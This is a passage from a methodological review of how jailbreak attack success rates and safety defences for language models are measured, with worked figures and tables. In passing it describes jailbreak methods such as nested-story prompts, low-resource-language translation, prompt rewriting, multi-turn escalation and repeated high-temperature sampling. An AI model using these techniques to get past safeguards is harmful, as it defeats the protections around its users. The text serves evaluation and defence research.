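Models differ in how they refuse, and a judge that classifies one style of refusal correctly may misclassify another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an attack paper in which both the rule-based judge and the GPT-4 judge often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as compliance. The judges rarely made this mistake on other models.

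Answer length may have a similar effect, since judge errors are a likely reason the token limit changed ASR in HarmBench. If the judge's error rate depends on answer length, it will differ between a model that usually writes long answers and one that writes short ones, even under the same token limit. Language models used as judges can also favour their own text, which is a problem when the judge is also a target.

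The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. In the attack paper that discusses Claude 2.1, the rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, respectively.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with human labels on responses from four open models. The researchers balanced the labelled responses so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. On responses to plain requests without an attack, the HarmBench judge's accuracy ranged from 45% for Llama-3.1-8B to 58% for Gemma-27B.

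The title overstates how inaccurate judges are in ordinary use. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, and they considered just 1,437 of these 6,642 responses harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for the harmful and non-harmful groups.) This selection leaves out the plain refusals that make up most responses and that judges usually get right, so the results describe accuracy on doubtful cases. They still suggest that a judge checked on one model's doubtful cases may do better or worse on another's.

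### Changing the judge

Many judges are language models following written instructions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, kept the instructions fixed and changed the language model. Their procedure splits a response into pieces, keeps those relevant to the original request, and checks whether they give a complete answer. They tested it on 330 human-labelled responses from GPT-4o-mini, after removing any that contained stock refusal phrases.

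In the table, precision is the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are correct, and recall is another name for the TPR. Together with the human labels, precision and recall imply the ASR in the last column. The correct ASR according to the human labels is about 22%.

| Model carrying out the judging | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.4% | 100.0% | 6.9% | 1.5% |
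| GPT-4o-mini | 97.3% | 93.2% | 94.5% | 22% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 92.0% | 88.7% | 75.3% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 76.8% | 86.3% | 25% |

Qwen's accuracy was 79%, only slightly better than the 78% that a judge would score by calling every response a failure. More capable models were not always better judges. GPT-4o made about three times as many errors as the smaller GPT-4o-mini, mostly by counting failures as successes. Gemini's errors were mostly successes that it counted as failures.

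The effect was stronger for StrongREJECT, a widely used set of instructions for rating whether a response refuses and how specific and convincing it is. When GPT-5.1 followed these instructions, its precision and recall both fell to zero, so it found none of the real successes. Huang and colleagues suggest that stronger models amplify any bias already in the instructions, and StrongREJECT's instructions are strict. Their ranking of judge models may not hold elsewhere, because GPT-4o-mini, the best judge, also wrote all the responses.

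Replacing an old judge with a new one can look like an improvement in safety. In *MUSE* (2026), which describes a testing platform, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 judged the same 190 conversation turns with identical instructions. GPT-4o counted 12.1% as compliance and GPT-5.2 counted 4.7%. If a team had used GPT-4o to judge last year's model and GPT-5.2 to judge this year's, the measured compliance rate could have more than halved without any change in how the models answered.

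Judges with different criteria can disagree even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translate the answer back into English. Across 50 requests to each of three models, these attacks had an ASR of 96.0% under keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 62.7% under a fine-tuned classifier and 2.7% under a rubric judge, a Qwen3 model following the StrongREJECT instructions. The attacks ranked first of eight under keyword matching and the classifier, and last under the rubric judge.

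The responses explain much of this. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final responses and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Such a response contains no refusal, but it doesn't help the attacker.

The rubric judge is not always the strictest of the three. For DeepInception, an attack that sets the request inside a nested story, the classifier counted no successes on any model, while the rubric judge gave a success rate of 37.3%. Nguyen and colleagues didn't check the rubric judge against independent human labels, so its figures can't be assumed to be the true rates either.

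### Correcting for known errors

A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{ASR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}$$

*ATTCK-R* (2026) uses this approach. In a human-labelled sample, its judge correctly identified 104 of 122 successes and wrongly flagged 15 of 157 failures, which gives a TPR of 85.2% and an FPR of 9.6%. The observed ASR, averaged over several targets, was 70.6%. The paper gives a corrected range of about 68% to 73%, but its own counts and formula yield about 81%, which would mean the judge understated the ASR by about ten percentage points.

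Even a correct calculation would not make the targets comparable, because it applies one pair of error rates to all of them. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the correction works only if each model has its own pair. The correction also amplifies noise when the judge is weak. With a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of 0.5, the denominator (TPR minus FPR) is 0.1, so a one-point error in the measured ASR becomes a ten-point error in the estimate.

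A judge whose errors run mostly in one direction can still distort a comparison if its error rates differ between conditions. The judge in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of a defence for models that take audio input, flagged 43 safe responses as unsafe and missed three unsafe ones in a sample of 500. The paper concludes that the measured ASRs are upper bounds and that the defence's benefit is, if anything, larger than reported. The second conclusion holds if the judge has the same error rates with and without the defence. If the defence changes how the model words its refusals, the false positive rate may change too, and the measured benefit could be too large or too small.

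### What extra attempts add

If each response to a request independently succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $K$ responses succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^K$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p = 1\%$, 392 attempts produce at least one success 98% of the time. The extra attempts raise the measured success rate without making any single attempt more likely to succeed.

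Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison from the paper that introduced Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings. The paper compared it with GCG, a string-search attack, and reported success rates on Llama 2 13B Chat of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. For every request, Generation Exploitation drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 in total. A scoring model chose the most promising response, and a classifier judged that one. GCG ran 500 search steps and then drew one response using the final string.

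GCG's search took a lot of computation, but GCG got fewer attempts, so the two rates estimate different quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest taking 392 of the 500 strings from GCG's search and scoring GCG on the best of them. Without such a run, we can't tell how much of the 58-point lead comes from the method and how much from the number of attempts.

To test whether the sampling settings themselves made the model easier to break, they then drew 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. On Llama 2 13B Chat, the one-shot ASR stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 ASR rose with temperature.

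These results are compatible because an average success rate doesn't determine the best-of-K rate. Suppose a model's average success rate is 20%. If it always answers 20% of the requests and never answers the others, the best-of-49 rate is also 20%. If it answers every request 20% of the time, the best-of-49 rate is almost 100%. Raising the temperature moved the model towards the second case. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one attempt, but fewer requests had almost no chance of ever succeeding.

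Extra attempts therefore help an attacker more on a model whose answers vary from one sample to the next. Developers recommend different sampling settings for different models, so running each model at its defaults changes both the weights and how much extra attempts help. The same settings can also affect models differently. For example, even the one-shot rate rose noticeably with temperature on Llama 2 7B Chat, but not on the 13B model.

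### Repeating the request without an attack

If an attack gets many attempts, its baseline should get them too. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large study of 17 attacks and sent them unchanged to Llama 2 7B Chat. With 50 responses per request at a temperature of 2.0, the ASR was 83%. The original study also gave its attacks about 50 attempts, but it reported a single-response baseline of 31% on this model. Its best attack reached 88%, and most were below 60%.

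The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the five-point difference doesn't measure what the best attack adds. Some of the requests are also ones a model could reasonably answer, which raises any success rate. Still, comparing the attacks with the 31% baseline would attribute to them a large effect that repetition alone might produce.

A temperature of 2.0 is unusually high, but Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at 0.8, the default in the software they used to run the models. They sent each of 50 unchanged AdvBench requests to Llama 2-7B 100 times. In their main benchmark, with one response per request, the model's ASR was zero under all three judges. With 100 responses per request, it was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric judge. One author read the responses and estimated the ASR at about 42%, but without formal criteria. Some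 responses that passed the looser checks were incoherent text containing words from the request.

Part of the rise therefore comes from the judge, because every extra response is another chance for a false positive. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of failures and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 failed responses 39.5% of the time. For a request with a success probability of $p$ per response, the chance that the judge flags at least one of $K$ responses is

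$$1 - (1 - q)^K, \qquad q = \mathrm{TPR} \times p + \mathrm{FPR} \times (1 - p)$$

Small differences in judge error between models matter much more when an attack counts as successful if any of several responses is judged harmful. Suppose two models never comply, but the judge's false positive rate is 0.1% on the first and 1% on the second. With one response per request, their expected ASRs differ by less than a point. With 100 responses per request and independent errors, the expected ASRs are 9.5% and 63.4%. In practice a judge will probably repeat its mistakes on similar responses to the same request, so false positives should accumulate more slowly.

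*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports a case where false positives may have decided the ranking of attacks. Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a prompt and tries up to 10,000 versions, had the highest ASR in one comparison. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision. This adjustment removes false successes but doesn't restore the real ones the judge missed, so the corrected rates are still estimates.

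### A lead that reversed with the budget

Changing the number of attempts allowed reversed the order of two attacks on the same model with the same judge. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception on Vicuna with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. DeepInception originally got one response per request. The rewriting attack ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each, for up to 25 responses, and the judge scored the five final ones.

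In a second experiment, they asked for five responses to each DeepInception prompt and cut the rewriting attack to one search of up to five rounds. Each attack then had at most five candidate responses per request.

| | Original budgets | Revised budgets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepInception | 32% | 66% |
| Rewriting | 64% | 16% |
| Lead of rewriting | +32 points | −50 points |

The experiment behind the 82-point swing changed two things at once, so it can't isolate the effect of the number of responses. As Nguyen and colleagues point out, the rewriting attack also lost four of its five starting points, which limits the prompts it can reach because each revision builds on the last. They ran each condition only once.

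DeepInception's gain is easier to interpret because its prompt stayed the same. If every request had a 32% chance of success per response, five independent responses would give an ASR of about 85%. The measured rate was 66%, possibly because some requests nearly always fail and repeating them adds little. Another model with the same one-shot rate could gain more or less from four extra responses.

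### Whether a success repeats

Best-of-K scoring counts an attack as successful if it works at least once in K attempts. To test whether a success is repeatable, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), researchers at Qualcomm, count a prompt as successful only if all $k$ evaluations label the result harmful. If each evaluation independently does so with probability $p$, the chance of passing all of them is $p^k$. For a borderline prompt with $p = 50\%$, the chance of passing all ten of ten evaluations is 0.1%, while the chance of passing at least one is 99.9%.

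One study tested four attacks on five models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, using two sizes of the Llama Guard classifier as judges. Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations tested. PAIR fell from 96% to 80%. The order of the attacks stayed the same, with PAIR ahead of TAP (a related attack that searches a tree of prompts) and TAP ahead of Best-of-N.

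The cause was the judge, whose verdicts vary when it samples its output at a temperature above zero. A borderline response can then count as harmful in one evaluation and safe in the next. At a judge temperature of zero, the ASR was the same for one evaluation and for ten. At a temperature of 1.0, it was 15 to 54 points lower than at zero. The largest drop was for Crescendo, an attack that escalates over several turns, which fell from 86% to 32% when a prompt had to pass ten evaluations. Setting the judge temperature to zero removes this instability, but if the judge misclassifies a response, repeated evaluations won't correct the error.

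Monteuuis and colleagues found that changing the target's temperature moved the ASR by up to 18 points, in no consistent direction. They conclude that papers need not report the temperature, because it didn't change the ranking of the attacks. That seems too lenient for comparisons between papers, where an 18-point difference could easily be mistaken for a better attack. Their conclusion also doesn't apply to best-of-K scoring, where Chouldechova and colleagues found that temperature had a large effect.

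Changing the attack's random seed shifted most results by up to 20 points, and shifted the Best-of-N result under the larger judge by 50 points. That test used only ten prompts, so each prompt accounted for ten points and the exact figures are unreliable.

The larger Llama Guard judge gave lower success rates than the smaller one, and the difference grew with the size of the target model, reaching 20 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. Switching to the larger judge would therefore improve the largest model's measured safety more than that of the smaller models, even if all their answers stayed the same.

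## Separating a defence from the model behind it

A defended system can turn down a harmful request because the defence stops it or because the model would have refused it anyway. The system's attack success rate reflects both, so it doesn't show what the defence contributed. Measuring that contribution requires a baseline without the defence, and the right baseline depends on how the defence works.

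### A baseline for each kind of defence

A filter, also called a guard, is a separate classifier that checks the prompt, the response or both. When it detects harm, it replaces the model's response with a fixed refusal. An instruction defence adds text to the prompt, usually the system prompt. A retraining defence changes the model's weights.

| Kind of defence | What it changes | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
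| Filter | What reaches the model or the user | Same checkpoint, chat template and thinking mode, with the filter off |
| Instruction | The prompt | Same checkpoint, chat template and thinking mode, without the added text |
| Retraining | The weights | The checkpoint before retraining, in the same chat template and thinking mode |

A filter's baseline is easy to run on an open model, because the filter doesn't change the model, but a hosted model may already have the provider's own filter. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an attack success rate near zero under one attack before they added any defence. The provider's filter returned blank responses to 82–93% of the prompts, so no added defence could have shown a benefit.

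An instruction defence may replace a model's default system prompt. Llama 2's original default was itself a safety instruction, so a new safety prompt would probably look less useful compared with that default than with an empty system prompt. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first measures the effect of changing the safety instruction and the second measures the effect of having one.

A retrained model should be compared with the checkpoint it was trained from. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also change how often a model refuses, so a useful second baseline is the same checkpoint fine-tuned for just as long on data without safety content. This would separate the effect of the safety examples from that of further training.

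Comparing a retrained model with the standard chat model of another family doesn't measure the retraining. Let $R$ be the retrained model, $M$ the checkpoint it started from, and $C$ the other family's chat model. Then

$$\mathrm{ASR}(C) - \mathrm{ASR}(R) = [\mathrm{ASR}(C) - \mathrm{ASR}(M)] + [\mathrm{ASR}(M) - \mathrm{ASR}(R)]$$

Only the second bracket is the effect of retraining, and the first can be much larger. When Wang and colleagues ran six attacks with no defence, the ASR was 78.3% for DeepSeek-7B-Chat and 13.5% for Llama-2-7B-chat. If a team retrained Llama 2 with a method that had no effect and compared the result with DeepSeek, the method would seem to lower the ASR by 64.8 points. If another team's method halved DeepSeek's ASR to about 39%, the retrained model's ASR would still be about 26 points higher than that of the original Llama 2.

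### Who produced the refusal

Zhang and colleagues measured how many of a defended system's refusals came from the filter. When their filter blocks a prompt, the system returns a fixed refusal and never queries the model. A blocked prompt therefore can't also produce a refusal by the model, and researchers can count the two separately. They find the filter's blocks by looking for its exact refusal text, then use a judge to count refusals among the other responses. If there are $g$ blocks and $m$ refusals by the model, the filter's share is

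$$\frac{g}{g+m}$$

This needs no new model runs if the researchers have saved the responses.

They applied the method to WildGuard, used as a text-only filter in front of two open models that accept text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each condition had 100 HarmBench requests. With the same filter, models, requests and judge, the filter's share ranged from 0% to 99% depending on the text it received.

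| What the filter read | Filter's blocks | Model's refusals | Filter's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed placeholder, because the request was in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The encoded prompt, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The original request behind the encoded prompt | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The settings are slightly less closely matched than Zhang and colleagues suggest. Their full list of outcomes includes image results for this filter only with unencoded requests, while the other two settings used encoded ones. This doesn't affect the zero, because the filter receives the same placeholder whatever the image contains.

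They thought of splitting the refusals only after collecting the data, so any pattern they found could be due to chance. They therefore registered two predictions and tested them on 20 new conditions, where both held. Repeating the two encoded settings gave nearly the same counts.

The 99% setting can't occur in deployment, because a real filter receives only the encoded request that the attacker sends. The original request exists only in the researchers' benchmark file. The next table shows how much access to the original request changes the measured ASR, in percent.

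| Model and encoding | No filter | Filter reads the prompt as sent | Filter reads the original request |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B, code | 57 | 48 | 1 |
| InternVL3-8B, logic | 39 | 25 | 1 |
| Pixtral-12B, code | 60 | 44 | 1 |
| Pixtral-12B, logic | 51 | 31 | 1 |

The filter lowered the ASR by 9 to 20 points when it read the prompt as sent, and by 38 to 59 points when it read the original request. The 9-point drop was not statistically significant. A results table would probably list both settings as "WildGuard", and a reader would take the larger drop as evidence of better detection.

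### How a defence can receive the original request

An evaluator can accidentally give a defence the original request, because a benchmark record may store that request beside the text the attacker sends. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem to the reference code for ECSO, a defence in which the model checks its own answer for harm and may write a new one. The code has only one field for the prompt, so it can't keep the two texts separate. They also checked the code of four other projects and one benchmark, but found no published result that the problem had inflated.

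ECSO's benefit depended heavily on whether it received the original request or the encoded prompt. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ECSO lowered the ASR for one encoding by 63 points when it received the original request, but by 3 points, which is not significant, when it received the encoded prompt. The researchers ran the two versions on different days. When they repeated both together on four combinations of model and encoding, ECSO still lowered the ASR by 23 to 49 points more with the original request.

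A further experiment contradicted the prediction that the original request would mainly help ECSO recognize harm. Giving the original request only to the step that judges harm had no significant effect, while giving it to the step that writes the new answer lowered the ASR by 18 and 26 points in the two clearest cases. In that step, the model answers the plain request instead of the encoded one, so the evaluation no longer tests the attack.

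SemanticSmooth, which rewords the prompt several times and chooses among the resulting answers, was hardly affected by which text its internal judge received. On InternVL3-8B with the code encoding, it lowered the ASR from 57% to 2% or 3% in either case. It always reworded the encoded prompt, so the original request could influence only which of the resulting answers it chose.

### Refusals are not the same as prevented harm

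Two systems can refuse almost equally often even when their filters produce very different numbers of those refusals. When the requests were in images and the target was InternVL3-8B, the system with GuardReasoner-VL, a filter that can read images, refused 100 of 100 requests, and the filter produced 99 of those refusals. The system with a text-only filter refused 91 requests, but the filter produced none of those refusals.

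Yet the 99 blocks prevented little harm. Only 8% of these requests succeeded on InternVL3 without a filter, so the model would have refused most of the blocked requests anyway. The same filter prevented far more harm on Pixtral-12B, which answers many more of these requests. The table gives the ASR in percent for the image condition on three targets.

| Target | No filter | WildGuard (text only) | Llama Guard 3 (text only) | GuardReasoner-VL |
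|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 8 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| Pixtral-12B | 60 | 59 | 61 | 2 |

The text-only filters blocked none of the requests in any row, and GuardReasoner-VL blocked 98 or 99. The difference in ASR between blocking nearly everything and blocking nothing is 4 points on Qwen3-VL-8B and 57 to 59 points on Pixtral-12B. When the requests came as text, the undefended ASR on Qwen3-VL-8B was only 3%, so a filter had even fewer successful attacks to prevent.

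The text-only columns also show how much the rates vary for reasons unrelated to the filter. These filters passed on every prompt unchanged, so the fall from 6% to 4% on Qwen3-VL-8B must come from variation in the responses or the judge's verdicts. A researcher who tested a new filter only on this target could mistake such a fall for a benefit.

Some studies combine the target's ASR and the filter's detection rate in one figure. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports an evasion attack success rate:

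$$\mathrm{eASR} = \mathrm{ASR} \times (1 - \mathrm{TPR})$$

The TPR is the share of jailbreak prompts that the filter detects. A filter with a TPR of 90% gives an eASR of 6% on a target with an undefended ASR of 60%, while a filter with a TPR of 50% gives an eASR of 2.5% on a target with an undefended ASR of 5%. The weaker filter gets the lower eASR because it protects a safer model.

The formula also assumes that the filter catches the same share of successful attacks as of failed ones, unless the researchers measure the TPR on successful attacks alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that this assumption failed for a probe, a simple classifier that reads the target's internal activations. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, or 64%. But whether a prompt succeeded with the probe on correlated at 0.965 with whether it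 succeeded with no defence. The probe had mostly blocked prompts that would have failed anyway, so multiplying the undefended ASR by 0.36 would greatly overstate its benefit.

A filter could also reach a 99% block rate by blocking everything. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues sent harmless requests to the same filters. GuardReasoner-VL blocked 11 of 100 ordinary harmless requests in images and 81 of 100 that the benchmark's developers had chosen because models often wrongly refuse them. False refusals also need to be measured without the defence. In the tests by Alotaibi and Ahmed, Vicuna-7B refused 8% of harmless requests with no defence, and Llama-2-7B-chat refused 50%. If Llama 2 with a filter refuses many harmless requests, most of those refusals could therefore come from Llama 2 itself.

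### Instruction defences across models and thinking modes

Wang and colleagues compared two system prompts, a role prompt that describes the model as a safe assistant and a task prompt that describes its task as giving safe answers. They also tried adding three example exchanges, either ordinary questions with answers or harmful requests with refusals. The table gives the ASR in percent under six attacks on AdvBench, calculated from the paper's safe rates.

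| Model | No defence | Role prompt | Role + ordinary examples | Role + refusals | Task prompt | Task + ordinary examples | Task + refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 13.5 | 4.5 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 17.0 | 7.2 |
| Pangu-7B | 15.7 | 5.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen-7B | 21.0 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 3.5 | 24.7 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 24.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 2.2 | 17.6 |
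| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 48.0 | 9.2 | 14.2 | 22.4 | 22.6 | 27.5 | 38.5 |

Without examples, both prompts lowered the ASR in every row, and again on HarmBench. The role prompt produced its largest drop in percentage points, 38.8, with Qwen3-8B's thinking on, but it removed the largest share of successful attacks with thinking off: 95%, against 81% with thinking on and 67% on Llama 2.

Adding ordinary examples raised the task prompt's ASR by 21.2 points on Qwen-7B. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered the ASR by 4.7 points with thinking off and raised it by 4.9 points with thinking on. Thinking mode is responsible for this reversal only if both Qwen3-8B results came from the same weights.

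These effects describe what the examples add to the task prompt, so they don't show whether the combination is better than no defence. On AdvBench, compared with no defence, the task prompt with ordinary examples lowered the ASR on Qwen3-8B with thinking off from 24.4% to 2.2%, but raised it on Llama 2 from 13.5% to 17.0% and on Qwen-7B from 21.0% to 24.7%. A team that tested only Qwen3-8B would recommend a defence that made the other two models easier to break. On HarmBench, the combination again raised the ASR on Llama 2, from 10.3% to 14.4%, but lowered it on Qwen-7B from 23.2% to 19.3%, so the increase on Qwen-7B may be specific to AdvBench.

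The paper mainly concludes that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. Its averages support this partly because they cover different models: the task-prompt averages include Qwen3-8B with thinking on, and the role-prompt averages leave it out. With all five rows in both, ordinary examples make almost no difference to the role prompt on average, and refusal examples raise its ASR by 0.9 points. The task prompt still does worse, by 6.6 points with ordinary examples and 8.7 with refusal examples. Across all four of the study's benchmarks, examples slightly reduced the average safety of both prompts, but results varied far more between models and benchmarks than these averages suggest. The advice to combine a role prompt with examples is sound for some of these models but wrong for Qwen3-8B with thinking on.

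### A guard that worked against one kind of attack

Even with the right baseline, a defence's measured benefit may depend on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven defences on Vicuna-7B against each of two attacks separately, using 100 harmful requests and three independent runs of each attack. One attack was a genetic search that recombines framing sentences. The other used a language model to rewrite the prompt based on the target's reply. The table gives the ASR in percent for four of the defences.

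| Defence | Genetic search | Rewriting by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 22 |
| Guard model | 3 | 19 |
| Safety system prompt | 75 | 7 |
| Voting over altered copies of the prompt | 65 | 19 |
| Filter for unlikely text | 72 | 24 |

Against the genetic search, the guard model was the only defence that helped much. Against the rewriting attack, the ASR with the guard was 19%, 3 points lower than with no defence, which is well within sampling noise for 300 attempts. About 78% of the rewriting attempts failed with no defence, so most of the roughly 81% that Alotaibi and Ahmed cite in the guard's favour would probably have failed without it.

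The safety system prompt showed the opposite pattern. It had no measurable benefit against the genetic search, but it had the lowest ASR of all seven defences against the rewriting attack. Researchers who tested only one of these attacks would have recommended a different defence depending on which one they used.

The genetic search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request, while the rewriting attack tried 24. Fewer attempts could explain why the rewriting attack did worse against the undefended model, and a longer attack might also overcome the system prompt. But fewer attempts can't explain why the rewriting attack did better against the guard. According to Alotaibi and Ahmed, the guard flagged the genetic search's framing sentences as a jailbreak attempt but classified the rewritten requests as harmless.

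Running a separate attack against each defence also makes the defended and undefended rates hard to compare, because they come from different prompts. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the ASR was 15% with no defence and 50% with the voting defence, but most of this gap came from stronger prompts that the search had found only while attacking the voting defence. When the researchers sent both systems the prompts found against the voting defence, the ASR was 42% with no defence and 53% with voting, and the difference was not significant. On Vicuna, voting helped in the same kind of test, lowering the ASR from 76% to 54% on the prompts found against the undefended model.

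Attacking each system separately estimates what an attacker who adapts to that system can achieve, provided the search is equally thorough for both. Sending the same prompts to both systems isolates the defence's effect on a given prompt, but it may miss prompts written specifically to get past the defence.

Combining defences makes it even harder to credit a result to any one of them. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* notes that earlier comparisons found no single best defence, and tests combinations while giving the attacks the same query budgets with and without them. Alotaibi and Ahmed show why a combination needs its own test. On Vicuna, they attacked six of their seven defences together, leaving out the guard. The separate results implied an ASR of 47%, counting only requests that had succeeded against every defence, but the measured rate was 57%. All seven together refused 83% of harmless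 requests, although only 60% of the harmless requests had been refused by at least one defence on its own.

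## Designing a matched comparison

Suppose a developer adds a defence to an open model and measures an attack success rate of 12% with thinking off. A published evaluation of the same model, without the defence and with thinking on, reports 30%. The defence seems to have lowered the rate by 18 points. Real comparisons with published baselines can easily take this form.

### The procedure in order

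1. State the claim, including the method, the backbone, the attack and the configurations it covers. Here the claim is that the defence lowers this checkpoint's ASR under one attack, with thinking on or off.
2. List everything that differs between the two conditions. The defence and the thinking mode both differ here. Because the 30% comes from another team, the chat template, system prompt, token limit and judge may differ too, but assume for this example that they match.
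3. Fix or cross each difference other than the method. Fixing a setting means using one value in both conditions, which limits the result to that value. Crossing it means testing the method at each value, which also shows whether the method's effect changes. The claim covers both thinking modes, so the developer has to cross them.
4. Run the baseline in every configuration, so that each defended result has an undefended one to go with it.
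5. Pair by request. Send the same requests in every cell of the grid and save each verdict, so that the analysis can compare each request with itself.
6. Test for an interaction before averaging over configurations.

The developer's grid has four cells, two of which nobody had run.

| | No defence | Defence | Reduction from the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 30% (published) | 26% | 4 points |
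| Thinking off | 15% | 12% (developer's result) | 3 points |

The apparent gain of 18 points splits into 15 points from the configuration and 3 from the defence:

$$30 - 12 = (30 - 15) + (15 - 12) = 15 + 3$$

With thinking on as the reference, the split is 14 and 4. With either reference, the defence accounts for less than a quarter of the apparent gain. As with the two attacks on two models, the two reported cells are not enough to work this out.

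### Pairing by request

The 4-point gain with thinking on could still be noise. Suppose the developer sent the same 200 requests with and without the defence and got these results:

| | Attack succeeds with the defence | Attack fails with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds without the defence | 46 | 14 |
| Attack fails without the defence | 6 | 134 |

Fourteen requests improved and six got worse. The other 180 had the same outcome in both conditions, so they don't favour either one. If the defence had no effect, each of the 20 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test, which Latif and colleagues used to compare thinking modes, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven. For $b$ changes in one direction and $c$ in the other,

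$$p = \min\left\{1,\ 2\sum_{j=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{j}\, 2^{-(b+c)}\right\}$$

With 14 and 6, $p$ is about 0.12, so the developer can't rule out chance.

The standard error of the 4-point gain is about 2.2 points with pairing:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{200}\left(\frac{14+6}{200} - 0.04^2\right)} \approx 0.022$$

Treating the two conditions as separate samples would give a standard error of about 4.5 points and a 95% interval of roughly −4.8 to 12.8 points. The paired analysis gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.3 to 8.3 points.

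Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the difference. Some requests are easy in both conditions and others are hard in both, and subtracting one verdict from the other removes this shared variation:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{paired}} = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{unpaired}} - \frac{2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A, s_B)}{n}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores in the two conditions. In the example, their correlation is 0.76. If the proportions stayed the same, running about 480 requests in both conditions would give an 80% chance of detecting the 4-point effect at the 5% significance level. With a different set of requests in each condition, the developer would need about 1,970 per condition.

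Pairing requires a verdict for each request, so the developer can't pair new results with a published percentage. This is another reason to rerun the baseline, unless the original team released its per-request verdicts.

A single response per request also leaves random variation in the answers. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove it, unless the study is about that temperature, because doing so changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions. In his example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At zero temperature, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, which triples the variance between questions.

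Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee repeatable answers. When Latif and colleagues ran one OLMo 3 checkpoint twice with the same greedy settings, only 63% of responses were identical on one benchmark and 55% on the other. They also compared a retrained model with the model it started from in two tests with greedy decoding. The retrained model's unsafe rate was 3.0 points higher in one test and 5.5 points lower in the other, although the recorded settings matched.

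They then drew eight responses per request and averaged the verdicts. Averaging still estimates the one-shot success rate, which best-of-8 scoring would not. The eight responses to one request aren't independent, so the analysis has to treat them as a group. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, does this by resampling whole groups of related observations. Requests built from the same attack template also have to be grouped. In two of Miller's examples with related questions, accounting for the groups roughly doubled the standard error in one and tripled it in the other.

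A study that compares several defences can use the extended paired test in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026). The study should also correct for the number of comparisons, including those it doesn't report. Latif and colleagues list six comparisons of final answers, so a simple correction divides the significance threshold of 0.05 by six, giving about 0.0083. Their OLMo 3 result on SORRY-Bench ($p=0.0090$) is significant at 0.05 but not after this correction.

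### Testing for an interaction

In the example, the interaction is the difference between the defence's two effects:

$$(30 - 26) - (15 - 12) = 1 \text{ point}$$

Suppose 10 requests improved and 4 got worse with thinking off. If the two effects vary independently, the standard error of the interaction is about 2.9 points and its 95% confidence interval runs from −4.7 to 6.7. The defence could therefore be several points more effective in either mode. A real study would calculate the standard error from the four verdicts on each request, without assuming independence.

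Under the same assumption, the interaction's standard error is twice that of the average effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes about four times as many requests. Many defence studies will be large enough to show that a defence works on average but too small to show whether it works equally well in both modes.

Whether the defence does more with thinking on or off also depends on the scale. With thinking on, it lowers the attack success rate by 4 percentage points, which is 13% of successful attacks. With thinking off, it lowers the rate by 3 points, which is 20% of them. Researchers should choose the scale before seeing the results.

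A non-significant interaction doesn't show that the effects are equal. An equivalence test can support that conclusion by checking whether the data rule out any difference larger than a margin set in advance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), a preregistered study of scaffolds (programs that wrap a model in extra steps), used a margin of 2 points. One scaffold lowered measured safety by an average of 0.8 points, which was statistically significant, but the test ruled out an average effect larger than 2 points.

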